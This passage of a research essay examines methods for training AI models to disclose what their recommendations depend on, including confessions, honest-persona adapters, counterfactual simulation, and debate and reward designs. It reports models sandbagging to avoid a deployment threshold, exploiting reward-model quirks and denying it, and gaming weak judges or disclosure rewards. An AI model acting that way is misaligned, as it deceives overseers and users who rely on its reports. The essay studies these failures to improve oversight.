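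OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all answers, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of its answers, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

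Confessions stayed honest even with a weak judge. In one experiment, the model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge missed more and more of these failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate until the model confessed to nearly all its failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that it is easier to admit a failure and point to the evidence than to invent a convincing denial. If a denial would fool the judge half the time, an honest confession still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

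Hiding a crux is harder for a model to confess than miscounting sentences. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model was told that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Confession training seemed to make the model less candid on this test. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. They also tried confessions on tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, which are closer to crux disclosure. On those tests, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the model's private reasoning.

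A developer could adapt the method to cruxes by asking the model which changes to the file would reverse its recommendation, then rerunning the model with those changes to check. Without the reruns, a judge who doesn't know the crux cannot tell that the report omits it, and the model might get the most reward by confessing to something minor. Suppose the judge would notice a missing crux 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest account of it and mark it wrong 5% of the time. Omitting the crux would then carry less risk of being marked wrong. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a model might answer honestly only the questions somebody thought to ask.

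In OpenAI's method, the same weights produce the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to review the model's responses as an "honest persona". The adapter is off while the model answers, so training it cannot change the answers. The researchers tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to exploit invented quirks of a reward model, such as higher scores for including population figures, and to deny doing so. The model never admitted this without the adapter, but reviews with the adapter on flagged 96.6% of the affected responses and 4.7% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model that read the same responses flagged 46.1% of the affected ones. The researchers trained each version only once and reported results for the best of several wordings of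 the review request, so the true detection rate may be somewhat lower.

### Explanations that let a reader predict the answer

If an explanation reveals a crux, a reader should be able to predict what the model would do if the crux changed. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, based a training reward on such predictions. They planted a hint in each question, then had a second model read the first model's reasoning and predict what it would answer if the hint were removed. Training favoured reasoning that led to a correct prediction. When the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, the first model also rewrote it to state the hint's influence and was trained on the new version.

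On one set of logic questions, the simulator went from detecting 12% of real influences to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The trained model could still follow the cue as long as it said so in its reasoning. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. The trained model reasoned that most people would call it wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

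The method worked much less well on changes that nobody had planted. When a model wrote related questions on the same topic, training improved the simulator's predictions by only about two percentage points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from changes in the model's answers, since a simulator that never saw the reasoning improved too. A model can therefore game the reward by becoming more predictable without explaining itself any better.

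Hase and Potts also found no transfer between planted cues and generic questions. Training barely helped with cues that argue against an answer. On a score that balances detection against false alarms, results for these cues rose from 53% to 57%, while those for cues that argue in favour rose from 34% to 72%. A model trained this way might admit that a good review led it to choose Alder, but not that a complaint led it to reject Birch. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that the subject matters too. Models' explanations helped readers predict the models' news summaries, but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions.

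In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to state general rules about its own behaviour. The model described how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and separately responded to examples. The reward depended on how well the description matched the responses. In a test, another model used each rule to write new requests that the Llama model should refuse. The Llama model refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards.

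The researchers also kept the rules fixed and trained the model's behaviour to fit them, which reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%. This approach is useful for safety rules but a problem for cruxes, because a model whose memo says that price is decisive could earn the reward by starting to choose suppliers on price. That would make the memo accurate but the recommendations worse.

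### Debate rules that make each side name a crux

In the fourth method, an opponent searches for the debater's cruxes. No one has published a test of this method, so the rules here are only a sketch. Each debater reads the file, chooses a side, and names up to three realistic changes that would reverse its choice. The opponent can then challenge one of these or propose a change that the debater did not name. A referee makes the change and runs fresh copies of the debater that have not seen the debate. The debater loses points if a change it named does not reverse the choice, or if a change it did not name does. The opponent loses fewer points for an unsuccessful challenge.

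These rules change a debater's incentives by letting an opponent have the debater rerun to test what its belief depends on, which ordinary debate doesn't allow. The rules of Li and colleagues already let a debater challenge an argument for being too sensitive to error, but those challenges concern whether the claim is true, not why the debater believes it.

The opponent could abuse the right to propose changes. If Alder's factory had burned down, any model would switch to Birch, so an opponent could always win by proposing that change. The referee has to rule out such far-fetched changes. Two copies of one model may also share blind spots and never challenge each other on them. And the rules only work if debaters choose their sides, because a debater has no cruxes for a side it was assigned.

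### A combined reward

A developer who wants a model to be both persuasive and candid could combine the goals in one formula:

$$R = P + \beta D - \gamma F$$

*P* is the increase in the manager's probability of choosing the recommended firm. *D* is the share of the recommendation's cruxes that the memo discloses, and *F* is the share of the memo's stated cruxes that fail the experimental test. The developer sets the weights β and γ. The last term resembles the penalty Wei and colleagues subtracted for dishonest strategies, but it penalizes false claims about the model's own reasons.

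Suppose the delivery date is the only crux and the model writes three memos in favour of Alder. The figures are invented, and γ is 0.2 throughout.

| Memo | *P* | *D* | *F* | Reward if β = 0.2 | Reward if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the price decisive | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Praises the price but calls nothing decisive | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Says the choice depends on the delivery date | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

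With the weaker disclosure term, the second memo scores highest, so training will favour hiding the crux. The candid memo scores highest once β exceeds 0.45, the amount of persuasion lost by being candid, as it does with the stronger term. Raising γ instead would not help, because the second memo makes no commitments and so avoids the penalty.

The threshold rises if the developer can't test every memo. If the developer tests only one memo in ten and gives the rest no disclosure reward, a candid memo receives β a tenth of the time. β must then exceed 4.5 for disclosure to raise the average reward, and such large, infrequent rewards would make training erratic. The formula also leaves out whether the recommendation is right. A candid memo in favour of the wrong supplier could also earn 0.70, so the developer would need to add a term for accuracy wherever somebody can check it.

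### Cruxes that are true but useless

A model can satisfy this reward by naming a crux that is safe to admit. Suppose a fourth memo praises the price and adds that the model would recommend Birch if Alder went bankrupt. This is a real crux, because if the file reported a bankruptcy, the number of rollouts that recommend Alder would fall from 90 in 100 to none. But Alder is a healthy firm, so the admission hardly puts the manager off, and *P* is 0.58.

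If the developer gives the full disclosure reward for any genuine crux, this memo earns 1.18 with β at 0.6, while the memo about delivery earns 0.70. Raising β wouldn't close the gap, because it would raise both scores equally. Weighting cruxes by their influence would widen it. Alder loses 78 recommendations when the delivery date changes and 90 when there is a bankruptcy, so the bankruptcy crux would earn more of the disclosure reward even though it is useless.

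Weighting by value of information solves the problem in this example. With the earlier 40% chance of late delivery, learning whether Alder would be late was worth 0.51 bits. If a bankruptcy would damage Alder's chances just as much but has a one-in-a-thousand probability, learning about it is worth about 0.0025 bits. The bankruptcy memo now discloses about half a percent of what there is to disclose. Its reward falls to 0.58, and the delivery memo again earns the higher reward.

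The persuader can't supply those probabilities itself, because it would gain by exaggerating the risk of bankruptcy. Dai and colleagues took theirs from prediction markets, but no market exists for most of the questions a purchasing manager asks. A separate forecasting model could provide estimates, but the persuader might eventually learn which risks that model overestimates.

Pres and colleagues encountered a version of this failure. When they rewarded agreement between rules and behaviour without further precautions, models often claimed to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation. Nobody could use that claim to predict a refusal, though it may have been true by the model's own idea of safety. So they required each rule to state what the model would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also used a panel of judges with conflicting moral outlooks, because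 such judges tend to disagree about vague rules but not precise ones. A disclosure reward could similarly count only cruxes that are precise enough to check.

Rewarding precise rules also requires cases that distinguish them from vague ones. When Pres and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-8B, a vague rule could score as well as a specific one because the model complied with almost everything. A developer training on supplier files would likewise need many files in which a realistic change reverses the recommendation.

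### Training on disclosure or only measuring it

The main argument for training is that asking is not enough. Hase and Potts told a model exactly how they would test its reasoning, but training still beat the best instruction by 25 points. Training can also teach a model to report things about itself that it could not report before. In another of Pres and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to imitate 100 biased coins, half of them only from sequences of flips. It imitated the coins in that half fairly well but could not state their biases. An evaluation would have revealed this gap without closing it. After the researchers rewarded the model for stating biases that matched its own flips, it did much better, even on ten coins left out of that training.

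The argument against rewarding disclosure is that a measure stops being independent once a model trains on it. The accidental penalty on Google's model changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts more than it changed the shortcuts, and a reward for good disclosures could go wrong in a similar way. A high score might then mean either that the model is candid or that it has learned which cruxes the test covers. To tell these apart, a developer could train on some kinds of edit and evaluate on others. The kinds must differ substantially, because Hase and Potts's training carried over well to new cues that resembled the old ones but helped little with dissuading cues and generic questions. A test on similar cues alone would have missed this.

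A test that is kept out of training can still lose some of its independence. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best disclosure score, that choice also rewards disclosure, though much more weakly than thousands of training updates would.

Cost is another reason to use investigations for measurement rather than training. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 edits and 30 responses to each, at $1 to $2 with Claude Opus as the investigator. Evaluating 500 memos would therefore cost up to $1,000, but checking 100,000 memos during training would cost $100,000 to $200,000. Cheaper investigators cut this by more than 90%, but the model's cruxes can change as it trains, so old results go out of date. Comparing rollouts to find candidate cruxes adds to the cost. Reber and colleagues calculate that matching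 every pair of cruxes from about 30 forecasts of one event would take about a million judgements, although their scoring model substantially reduces the computation for each comparison.

A model has limited knowledge of its own cruxes, so it may not be the best one to report them. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on identical data about themselves and about each other, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. If that holds more widely, a developer could train a separate model to list the adviser's cruxes and leave the adviser unchanged. Dietz and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since an outside model missed more than half of what the adapter found. But Karvonen and colleagues' models had been trained on data about the model they were predicting, while the outside model had never learned about the invented quirks and might have done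 better with the right training.

If the adviser does write the report, Karvonen and colleagues suggest training it to do so in the last stage of training, with a penalty for changes to the rest of its behaviour. In a preliminary trial, the penalty worked as intended but did not improve the model's predictions about itself. The penalty would stop a model from earning the reward by changing what its recommendations depend on. It would also leave the memos as persuasive and as selective as before.

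That may be acceptable where one-sided argument is legitimate. A defence lawyer should not list the reasons to convict in a closing speech, and a debater assigned to Birch would fail at the task by announcing that Alder looks better. A disclosure term in the reward for such a speech would penalise the model for doing its job, so the model should disclose its crux in a separate report instead. It argues for Birch as well as it honestly can, then states in the report that it would choose Alder and that this choice depends on delivery by 3 March. The judge who sets the reward for the speech must not see the report during training, or candour in the report would again lower the model's reward.

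Outside training, someone still has to decide who reads the report. A developer who keeps it for internal monitoring may learn a lot about the model, but the purchasing manager would still have only the memo.
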